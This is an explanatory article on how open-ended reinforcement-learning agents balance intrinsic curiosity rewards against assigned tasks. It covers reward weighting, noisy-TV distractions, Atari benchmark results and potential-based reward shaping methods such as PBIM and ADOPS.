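# How open-ended agents choose between exploration and assigned goals

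## What drives does an open-ended agent have, and what has to be arbitrated?

Open-ended learning is the continued acquisition of knowledge and skills without a fixed set of tasks. Researchers in robotics and machine learning build robots and programs, called agents, that learn this way by acting on their surroundings. Because no task directs the agent, its designers give it a reward that it computes for itself, for instance when it meets something new or gets better at something. But people mostly want robots to be useful, so they also assign them tasks and set limits. A robot then has to pursue both its own rewards and its assigned tasks with the same body and in the same limited time. An arbitration rule is the part of the design, sometimes just one number in a formula, that determines which drive or goal directs behaviour or learning at a given moment.

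Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Take a household robot, a wheeled base with one arm and a camera, whose owner wants the kitchen table cleared after meals. At each time step the robot is in some state $s$ (where the arm is, where the plates are, how full the battery is) and takes an action $a$, such as closing the gripper. The kitchen then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward $R(s,a)$, which is just a number: say 10 when the last plate is in the dishwasher and 0 at every other moment. The robot's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected discounted return, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define by a sum that, written out, begins

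$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\bigr].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, ten points that arrive ten steps from now count for about 3.5. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) notes that only the immediate reward counts when $\gamma=0$, and that the policy becomes more farsighted as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

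The kitchen and the robot's body determine the states, the available actions and how each action changes the state. The designer chooses the reward, which is the only part of this scheme that reflects what anyone wants. A sparse reward is hard to learn from. If the robot gets a reward of 10 for clearing the table and 0 for everything before that, it has nothing to learn from until it clears a table by accident. This is the usual practical reason for adding a second reward.

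### Intrinsic does not mean internal

The task reward, also called extrinsic reward, scores the assigned task. The agent computes intrinsic reward for itself from novelty, surprise, information gained or skill gained. Some authors distinguish the two by whether they come from outside or inside the agent. For example, Lieberman (2020), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems*, contrasts goals that an external entity gives a system with the system's own goals.

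Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, call that a confusion. They follow the psychologists Ryan and Deci, who define an intrinsically motivated activity as one done for its own satisfaction rather than for a separate result. Their example is a child who does homework thoroughly. If the child fears punishment, the motivation is external and extrinsic. If the child believes homework leads to a dream job, the motivation is internal, since nobody else is pressing, but still extrinsic, because the job is a separate result. The motivation is intrinsic only if the child enjoys the maths problem as much as a video game.

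Since machines have no enjoyment to consult, Oudeyer and Kaplan borrow a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the robot expected and what it saw, regardless of what the information is about. By this criterion, a reward for surprising situations is intrinsic, but a reward for a full battery is not, because its signal has to represent energy, even though the battery, sensor and reward are all inside the robot. A robot can therefore have a drive of its own that is unrelated to curiosity, such as keeping its battery charged, and that drive can also compete with an assigned task like clearing the table.

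*Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motivations by their function. Extrinsic motivations serve the user's goals (in animals, the supply of material resources) and bring immediate benefits. Intrinsic motivations serve the acquisition of knowledge and skills, which benefit the agent only later, when it uses them. Hunger returns after it is satisfied, but the pull of a particular piece of information mostly disappears for good once the agent has it. Because the intrinsic reward changes as a robot learns, a balance between the two kinds of motivation that suits its first day in the kitchen may be quite wrong by its hundredth.

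The robot still does not choose its intrinsic reward. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that even in agents that select their own experience, an engineered signal defines what counts as progress. People therefore supply both the task and the curiosity that the agent has to arbitrate between.

### Five families of intrinsic reward

The formulas differ in what they pay for, and the differences matter for what the robot ends up doing.

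Novelty pays for rarely visited states. If $N(s)$ counts the robot's visits to state $s$, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, use

$$r=-\log\frac{N(s)}{\sum_{s'}N(s')}.$$

A cupboard with one visit in a thousand scores about 6.9, while a tabletop with half the visits scores about 0.7. The score doesn't depend on whether the cupboard holds anything worth learning.

Prediction error pays for surprise. The robot forecasts the next state, $\hat s_{t+1}$, and earns the size of its mistake:

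$$r=\lVert \hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert .$$

An agent rewarded for events it fails to predict gets a large reward the first time it sees an egg roll off the counter. It also keeps getting rewarded for watching anything that stays unpredictable, so it can end up watching noise.

Information gain pays for a change in the robot's model of the world. It compares the model's probabilities after an observation with those before it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

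$$r=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{after}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{before}}\right).$$

A robot that already knows a die is fair gains nothing from another throw if its probabilities describe how dice behave in general, but it gains the full $\ln 6$ from every throw if they describe how this die has landed. The second case is a trap that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls "camping on a toy".

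Learning progress pays for improvement, in prediction or in competence. With $e$ for the error,

$$r=e_{\text{earlier}}-e_{\text{now}},$$

where the error is either a wrong forecast or the distance by which the robot missed a goal it had set itself. The comparison has to be like with like. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that turns from a leaf in the wind to a white wall: its errors drop sharply, and a careless formula would reward it for progress although it has learned nothing. One remedy is to group similar situations and track the errors within each group.

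Empowerment pays for influence over future states. It is the largest amount of information that the robot's choice of action $A$ can carry into the next state $S'$:

$$r=\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Empowerment measures an agent's control, not its learning, which makes it hard to group with the other drives. If four moves reliably lead to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits. It is lower on a wet floor, where the wheels slip and the outcomes of the moves overlap. Oudeyer and Kaplan class empowerment as a knowledge-based reward, Baldassarre places it outside the group that measures knowledge, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) finds its theoretical relation to rewards that improve a model unclear.

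Mantiuk and colleagues gave the same simulated agent several of these rewards to see how much its behaviour would differ. The agent starts in a corner of a grid, behind a bottleneck of walls and lava. Lava ends the episode, and patches of ice send the agent in random directions. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it kept returning to the ice, which stayed unpredictable however much experience it had, and often slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died and never left its starting state. Adding the two rewards together gave more discoveries per death than either reward alone. These are small worlds with hand-made states, and the advantage of the combination shrank when the researchers switched to Dreamer, an agent that learns its own model of the world from images. Even with no assigned task in the grid, the agent already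 had competing drives to arbitrate between.

### Goals of the agent's own

The rewards discussed so far are for states and events, but many open-ended agents work with goals instead. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, takes a goal $g$ as an extra input, so one network can learn to put a cup in the sink, open a drawer or wipe a counter. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. In standard goal-conditioned learning, engineers supply both. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates, selects and practises its own goals.

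This splits the robot's decisions into two levels, which Oudeyer and Kaplan had already separated. The agent picks a goal on a slow time scale and picks movements that might reach it on a fast one. Intrinsic reward can act on the choice of goal alone. In that case, a robot that has lately been improving at opening drawers practises drawers, and its movements are judged only by whether the drawer opens.

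The term "open-ended" is common, but Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found no consensus on what makes such learning open-ended. They proposed as the core property that a process keeps producing, from time to time and without end, elements that an observer considers novel. *DREAM Architecture* (2020) instead requires that the system can learn a task when its designer knew neither the task nor the domain, and can carry experience from one learning session to the next.

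An objective is more useful here than a definition, because it tells us when the exploring was any good. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, divide the robot's life in two. In an intrinsic phase it explores freely. In an extrinsic phase people assign it tasks that were unknown while it explored, and its score is how well it does on them:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\tau(g)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a\mid s,g,\theta)}\,R(g)\right].$$

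Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the robot's controller, $\tau(g)$ for the distribution from which the later tasks come, and $R(g)$ for the reward on task $g$. For example, the robot might spend a week alone in the kitchen and then be asked to do twenty things. The formula contains no intrinsic reward, so novelty and the other intrinsic rewards are useful only if they help the robot do the later tasks.

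*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards. Rewards based on prediction and uncertainty generally did best, though no single reward was best in every setting. On many simulated movement tasks, agents that had only explored matched agents trained on the task. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, the best exploration-only agent reached 51% of the task-trained agents' performance. Exploration also helped agents learn the Craftax task afterward. After 500,000 steps of training on it, an agent that kept the world model it had learned while exploring scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch.

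### Where the arbitration happens

The two-phase objective puts exploration and the assigned task in separate phases. Outside a benchmark they usually overlap, as when a robot learns to handle an unfamiliar pan while clearing the table. Baldassarre notes that running both at once calls for "suitable arbitration mechanisms". Designers have put these mechanisms in four places.

The simplest is the reward sum. The agent maximises a mixed objective, whose reward at each step is

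$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t+\lambda\, r^{\text{int}}_t ,$$

and the weight $\lambda$ does all the arbitrating. Yu and colleagues write the sum with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, which comes to the same thing, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best; their 0.2 is 0.25 in the form above. What the sum creates is an exchange rate. Suppose the owner sets $\lambda$ at 0.1, which sounds cautious. Thirty steps among unfamiliar cupboards at a novelty reward of 5 each then bring in 15 points, discounting aside, and the cleared table brings in 10. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) makes the underlying point that an agent with an intrinsic reward still maximises a single number. In a plain sum, nothing marks the table as the part that people actually asked for.

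A designer can instead use separate times or separate policies for exploration and assigned tasks. Keller and colleagues train one policy on intrinsic reward and another on task reward, and the task reward doesn't change the exploring policy or the world model during free exploration. The household robot might explore at night and clear tables by day. Nobody has to decide how much one reward is worth relative to the other, but somebody has to write a schedule or a rule for switching.

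An autotelic agent can arbitrate between exploration and assigned goals when it chooses which goal to pursue. The owner's request is one goal among many, and the selection rule determines how often the agent pursues it. If the rule selects goals only by learning progress, a robot asked to clear tables stops choosing that goal just when it has become useful, because its progress falls to zero once it can clear them reliably.

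Finally, an agent can arbitrate by ranking its purposes. Baldassarre and colleagues define a purpose as what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid, stated independently of any particular setting. For example, "do not break objects" applies in every kitchen. The robot carries internal versions of these purposes, either hardwired as needs or learned as missions, and each has a priority relative to the others. A purpose can also direct exploration before it starts. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) uses a language model to identify which objects in view matter for the user's purpose, then biases the robot's exploration towards them. One robot could combine all four mechanisms by ranking its purposes, choosing a goal that serves the top one, and practising that goal at set times with a mixed objective.

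Baldassarre and colleagues raise two reasons to care which arbitration rule a robot has: it may spend its time on knowledge that is of no use to its owner, or it may behave in ways the owner never wanted. In the kitchen, exploration displaces the task when the robot is still opening cupboards while the plates are on the table. It does harm when the table is clear but the robot has dropped six glasses to improve its model of glass. Fixing one problem can leave the other. Restricting exploration to the night keeps it from delaying the task but doesn't stop the robot from breaking glasses, and a strict ban on touching glass doesn't stop it from spending whole days exploring the cupboards. Displacement is also easier to notice because it lowers the task score, whereas broken glasses affect the score only if someone included them in the reward.

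## How does curiosity crowd out an assigned task?

An agent can neglect its task even when its learning algorithm works correctly. If the intrinsic reward is large enough or lasts long enough, neglecting the task scores best under the mixed objective, and a better learning algorithm only finds that policy sooner.

### The corridor calculation

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor that pays an intrinsic reward of 1 at every step, for ever, which the mixed objective multiplies by the weight $\lambda$. The task site is ten steps away and pays a task reward of 1 per step once the agent is there. The discounted returns for staying and for going are

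$$V_{\text{corridor}}=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{task}}=\sum_{t=10}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}=\frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the corridor is worth $10\lambda$ and the task 3.49, so the agent abandons the task once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.35. Both values include the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it cancels and the threshold is $\gamma^{10}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold rises to about 0.90, because the agent discounts the reward less over the walk to the site. A longer walk lowers the threshold. If the site were thirty steps away, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ would abandon the task at any $\lambda$ above about 0.04.

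This assumes that the corridor's bonus never fades, that the agent earns no bonus on the way to the task site or at it, and that the agent already knows the rewards in both places. It also assumes that the task keeps giving reward, which fits guarding a door better than clearing a table. If the task instead gives a single reward of 1 and the agent can then walk back, the agent misses twenty steps of bonus. The threshold then falls to about 0.04 with $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.05 with $\gamma=0.99$, so a weight of 0.1 is too high for a one-off task at this distance.

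Assuming that the agent knows both payoffs favours the task. An agent that has never reached the site has no record of any task reward, so even a tiny $\lambda$ can keep it where the bonus is. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, point out that the policy that maximises the sum of the two rewards need not maximise the task reward, and that early in training, when everything is novel, an agent can settle for nearby bonuses and never find the task reward.

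### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that do not

Many bonuses shrink with experience. Count-based ones often give $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th visit to a state. If the whole corridor counts as one state, staying for one more step earns $\lambda/n$ or $\lambda/\sqrt{n}$ but delays the task by a step, which reduces its discounted reward by 0.35 when $\gamma=0.9$. At $\lambda=1$, nearly three times the earlier threshold, a bonus of $1/n$ keeps the agent in the corridor for two steps and $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps it there for eight. A shrinking bonus therefore only delays the task, whereas a constant bonus at the same $\lambda$ would keep the agent in the corridor forever.

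An agent may keep neglecting its assigned task after its bonus for exploring has shrunk. Agents usually act on a learned estimate of how much reward each action leads to, and Morere and Ramos (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that old bonuses persist in this estimate. The agent then explores too much and may get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states.

Prediction error may never fade. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes: too little experience, randomness in the outcome, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict the outcome, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first is a reason to explore, and the other three can persist however long the agent stays. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an exploration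 bonus that persists may bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task.

Burda and colleagues designed random network distillation (RND) to respond mainly to the first cause. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to copy those numbers. The copying error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. Since the first network always gives the same output for the same input, the second never has to predict a random outcome.

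### The noisy TV

The standard example of a bonus that does not fade is a television showing random pictures. Suppose the agent's reward is its surprise, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what it saw. If each press switches the television to one of eight equally likely channels, the agent receives a reward of $\ln 8\approx 2.08$ every time, even if it has a perfect model of the television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

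In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested whether a TV could distract a curious agent from its task. The agent started in the first room of a nine-room simulated maze and received a reward of 1 only for reaching the last room. With a curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to get there every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically. Some agents reached the goal consistently after long enough training, but others still had not by the end of the experiment.

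One of the two bonuses in that test was supposed to resist such distractions. It measured prediction error only on features that help infer the agent's actions, so that it would ignore noise the agent cannot influence. The remote control defeats this because the agent's button press causes the noise.

Randomness in a game can have the same effect as the television. The RND study also trained an agent on ordinary prediction error in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must find keys and cross many rooms before scoring much. The game program sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. Near a doorway, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it through, and it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, against 2,497 for an agent trained on the game score alone.

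*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reports newer tests and still calls robust exploration around noisy TVs an open problem. In one test, an agent drives a car in a valley and can also choose an action that freezes the car and shows random readings. The researchers measured how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited during training. Adding the noise cut coverage from 91% to 13% for the bonus based on the agent's own actions, and from 46% to 28% for RND. Coverage for the paper's own bonus, a form of learning progress, fell only from 77% to 67%, because it rewards learning and the agent can't learn anything from noise. Without the noise, three other bonuses did better than it, covering about 90%.

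The researchers also tested agents on Atari games with the task reward included, adding idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. The agent whose exploration bonus worked best on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* lost its entire score once the photographs were available, while the agent with the learning-progress bonus lost 3.9%. The learning-progress bonus was the researchers' own method, and they designed the noise to expose weaknesses in its rivals, but the total loss still shows that a distraction can completely displace a task.

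Even a fading bonus can favour a display from which the agent can learn nothing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and keeping a display running. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. The display answers button presses with partly random digits and colours, but the agent already knows their probabilities, so it learns nothing from seeing them.

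Every policy that maximises discounted surprise or empowerment provably skips the inspection, as does every policy that maximises a particular count-based bonus over 64 steps or more. That bonus shrinks each time an observation recurs, but the display spreads its output over four different observations, so its bonus stays larger than a blank screen's. The example has no task reward and concerns ideal policies in a tiny world. It doesn't show how often such a display would distract trained agents, but better training on these rewards would not help.

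### From moving dots to Atari

Chen and colleagues built a small navigation game that closely resembles the corridor calculation. The agent sees only a 5-by-5-pixel area around itself. A goal at the top of the map gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there, and a corridor at the bottom contains red dots. The dots move to new random positions at the start of each episode, or attempt at the game. Because the arrangement kept changing, the RND bonus lasted throughout training, even though RND's designers meant it to avoid the noisy TV. Over five repetitions, the agent trained on the mixed objective received less task reward than one trained on task reward alone.

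The designers of that game chose the distraction, so it shows only that crowding out can happen. For a sense of how common it is, Chen and colleagues compared the same two kinds of training on 61 Atari games. They estimated the probability that adding RND gives a better score than training on the task reward alone, taken across all the games. It was 0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.52, which is what one would expect if the bonus made no difference. But it made a large difference in individual games. RND was far ahead on *Montezuma's Revenge* and far behind on *James Bond*, and the measure counts wins without regard to their size. (The researchers' own method, EIPO, which adjusts the weight under a constraint on task reward, reached 0.65.)

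Tuning a fixed weight for the bonus did not solve the problem, because the best weight differed between games. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ in a subset of games. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward substantially improved the result on *James Bond* but worsened it on *Yars' Revenge*. A game's difficulty did not reliably indicate which weight to use either, since *James Bond* counts as easy to explore and yet a high weight beat a low one there. The corridor calculation gives one reason to expect this, because the threshold depends on how far away the task reward is and how often the agent receives it, and both vary from game to game.

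An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), found much the same with a different learning algorithm. It kept the agent and the amount of training fixed and changed only the exploration method. The baseline had no bonus and used $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. The bonuses clearly beat the baseline on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game on which the researchers had tuned them. They did no better than the baseline on five of six hard-exploration games, and they typically lowered the score on easier games.

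*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the study, tested whether tuning on one unusual game had made the agents too curious and whether they needed more training. Retuning two of the bonuses on five other games did not change the overall result, nor did training on the hard games for 1 billion frames instead of 200 million. Across 60 games, improvements on a few came with roughly equal losses on others. The most consistent method explored by adding noise to the network's weights and did not change the reward, although it did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*. I take that as evidence that the altered reward causes much of the harm on easy games, more than exploration itself does.

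These benchmarks are several years old, but later work has not overturned them. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier benchmarks as evidence that bonuses do better on a few hard-exploration tasks but about as well on average as adding noise to the agent's actions or policy. In the paper's own tests on 57 Atari games, adding a reward that changed at random with each attempt gave a higher overall score than adding RND's bonus. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) reports that RND and two other standard bonuses can hinder learning where the task reward is frequent. However, *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an information-gain bonus beat the same learning algorithm without a bonus on mazes, small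 Atari-like games and control tasks. That is good evidence for one bonus on those tasks, though they included mazes and sparse rewards, where a bonus can help most.

### Where task-only training fails

Setting $\lambda$ to zero can also leave the task undone. In the nine-room maze without the television, the agent trained on task reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from.

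The RND study shows the same thing on several Atari games. Its researchers trained agents on six games with rare rewards, for up to about 2 billion frames, and recorded these average final scores:

| Game | Task reward only | Task reward plus RND |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 8,152 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 8,666 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,859 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,906 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,282 |
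| *Pitfall!* | 0 | −3 |

The bonus made a very large difference on the first three games and little on the others. It also kept influencing the RND agent after the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*. At that stage, the agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull.

Curiosity can also help with the task. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for prediction error, not for game score, and one version outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. In *Breakout*, hitting more bricks produces patterns that are harder to predict, while losing returns the agent to a familiar opening screen. The researchers suggest this is because game designers lay out their games so that seeking novelty leads players through the task. But in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents could do worse than random play.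 A game made to hold a person's interest is also probably an easier test than a kitchen task such as putting away plates, where the most surprising action is rarely the one required.

In one kind of task, curiosity does not conflict with the assigned goal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyses a simplified dictation exercise in which an agent must keep answering correctly to receive more task reward and more observations. The agent therefore gains no exploration bonus by stopping the task. The paper proves that, when every correct answer earns a task reward, adding a non-negative bonus of any weight, computed from the observations so far, leaves the set of best policies unchanged.

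## Can the reward be designed so that curiosity does not change the final behaviour?

The agent in the corridor neglects its task because staying there scores higher under the mixed objective than walking to the task site. Designers have tried to change the reward so that the policy that scores best at the end of training is also one of the best at the task. The simplest methods keep the bonus small or let it fade. Stronger methods add the bonus in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, or lower its weight whenever task performance suffers.

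### Fixed and fading weights

The safe weight in the corridor depends on the distance to the task reward, which designers mostly don't know when they add an exploration bonus. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. When Chen and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for individual Atari games, the value that made the bonus about as large as the task reward was 5 in *Venture* and 388 in *Enduro*. Many bonuses also shrink during training, so their influence can change even when the weight is fixed.

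A designer can instead lower the curiosity bonus's weight to zero on a schedule. Once it reaches zero, the agent trains on task reward alone, so the bonus can no longer affect which policy is best. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), proposed by Behboudian and colleagues in 2022, lowers the weight linearly to zero before training ends.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this schedule in *Montezuma's Revenge* with the RND bonus, with the weight reaching zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, probably because the usual starting weight is too high for this game and the schedule soon lowered it to a better value. As the weight approached zero, the score dropped rapidly and never recovered. The best policy for the reward was now the best policy for the task, as PIES is designed to ensure, but the agent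 could no longer learn it. The more elaborate methods can also preserve the best policy without ensuring that the agent learns it.

### A bonus that cancels out

In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a bicycle-riding agent an extra reward for moving towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward each time it approached the goal and never arriving. The obvious fix is to subtract as much reward when the agent moves away as it gains when it moves closer. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a theorem in 1999. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) traces the theorem's later extensions.

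The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that expresses how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then adds the reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over $N$ steps. Each step adds a term $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, and the next step subtracts exactly the same term, so everything between the two ends cancels:

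$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends on where the agent starts and finishes, not on its route. Suppose a hallway has potential 2, a cupboard has potential 10 and $\gamma=0.9$. A robot that goes from the hallway to the cupboard receives $0.9\times10-2=7$. Going back gives it $0.9\times2-10=-8.2$, or $-7.38$ after discounting. The round trip totals $-0.38$, the same as it would get for standing in the hallway for two steps, so the robot gains nothing by going in circles.

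If the agent acts forever and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The same holds from any later state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the best return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping turns it into $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$, which shifts the value of every action in that state equally.

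The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state, not on the action, and that the extra reward use the same discount factor as the task. The agent must also either act forever or end every attempt in one fixed final state. Later work relaxed some of these conditions, for instance by allowing potentials that change over time.

A reward that never changes the ranking of policies can still speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested setting $\Phi(s)$ to the best return obtainable from $s$, if the designer knows it. In a deterministic environment, the task reward plus the shaping reward is then 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A robot clearing a table can then tell whether each step was good as soon as it takes it, instead of waiting until the table is clear.

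### Making curiosity pay back its bonus

Applying this theorem to a curious agent raises two problems. The first is that many tasks come in episodes that can end in different places. The leftover term $\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)$ then matters, because the agent can influence where the episode ends. With the numbers above and a ten-step episode, finishing at the cupboard is worth about 3.5 extra points and finishing in the hallway about 0.7, so the robot has a reason to stay near the cupboard as the episode ends. In 2017 Grzes solved this for ordinary potentials by setting the potential at the end of every episode to zero.

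The other obstacle is that curiosity bonuses are not functions of the current state and the next one. RND's bonus for seeing a cupboard depends on everything its second network has trained on so far. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this by noticing that any stream of rewards already has the required form. Let $U_t$ be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step $t$ to the end of the episode. The bonus at step $t$ is then

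$$F_t=U_t-\gamma\,U_{t+1},$$

which is a potential-based reward with $\Phi_t=-U_t$. Nobody has to know $U_t$ in advance, because the agent only needs the bonus itself.

That leaves the end of the episode. For the best policy to stay the same, the leftover $\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N-\Phi_t$ must not, on average, depend on the action the agent takes at step $t$. An ordinary bonus violates this boundary condition, since actions affect how much bonus is still to come. Forbes and colleagues restore it by choosing the final potential so that the last step takes back everything the agent has received:

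$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n .$$

If an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode, it receives a penalty of about 2.35 on the last step. After discounting, the penalty comes to 1.9, which cancels the two bonuses. Forbes and colleagues call this method potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The proof that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged assumes that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. RND and visit counts satisfy this assumption, but empowerment generally doesn't.

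The large deduction at the end may teach the agent that the place where it usually finishes is bad. To counter this, a normalised version subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the final deduction is zero on average.

Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was largest for squares not yet visited in that episode. In the setting where this bonus most often changed the best policy, the agent with the ordinary bonus needed about 6.1 million training steps to reach the goal reliably and then took 62 steps per episode. The agent with normalised PBIM needed about 1.3 million training steps and then took 51 per episode. Agents with no bonus or with non-normalised PBIM never learned the task in that setting.

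In the mildest setting, the agent learned fastest with the ordinary bonus, taking 1.5 million steps against 1.7 million with normalised PBIM, although PBIM's final policy was slightly better. PBIM's bonus guides the agent only until it learns that the bonus is later deducted and so is worthless in the long run. The researchers suspect that in an easy world the agent learns this too early.

Another experiment used a cliff-walking task in which RND was only a distraction. The agent with the ordinary RND bonus never reached the goal, while the agent with normalised PBIM did as well as one with no bonus. On a longer cliff, where exploration should have helped, the PBIM agent scored higher on average than the agent with no bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable route.

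### Does a harmless bonus still guide exploration?

A bonus that has no effect on which policy is best may also have little effect on learning. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a hard test of this objection because agents rarely score there without a bonus. When Forbes and colleagues ran PBIM on it, the agent almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and with $\gamma=0.99$, a bonus from the first step has grown by a factor of about $10^{19}$ when PBIM subtracts it at the last step. The researchers ran each version of PBIM only once, but they saw subtractions of that size in the training data, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

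A more general version of the method, generalized reward matching, takes back each bonus after a set delay rather than at the end of the episode. In the small grid worlds, some delays worked better than either PBIM or the ordinary bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the shortest delay, a single step, worked best but still scored significantly below plain RND over ten runs. There may be no good delay in a game like this. With a long delay, the amount taken back becomes extremely large. With a delay of one step, the agent receives roughly the change in novelty since the previous step, which is a much weaker incentive to explore.

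The researchers' method, ADOPS, corrects the bonus only where it would change a decision. It uses two estimates of future reward, one for the task and one for the bonus. If an action is worse than usual for the task but the bonus would make it look at least as good as usual, ADOPS reduces the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good as usual for the task but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. Otherwise it leaves the bonus alone, so one action can keep a larger total bonus than another, which potential-based methods rule out. The guarantee that the bonus does not change the final behaviour assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy when an obvious small improvement exists.

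All three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than plain RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The difference was statistically significant for the version that phases in the correction gradually to allow for poor estimates early in training. This result covers one game and one bonus, but PBIM, reward matching and PIES all failed on that game.

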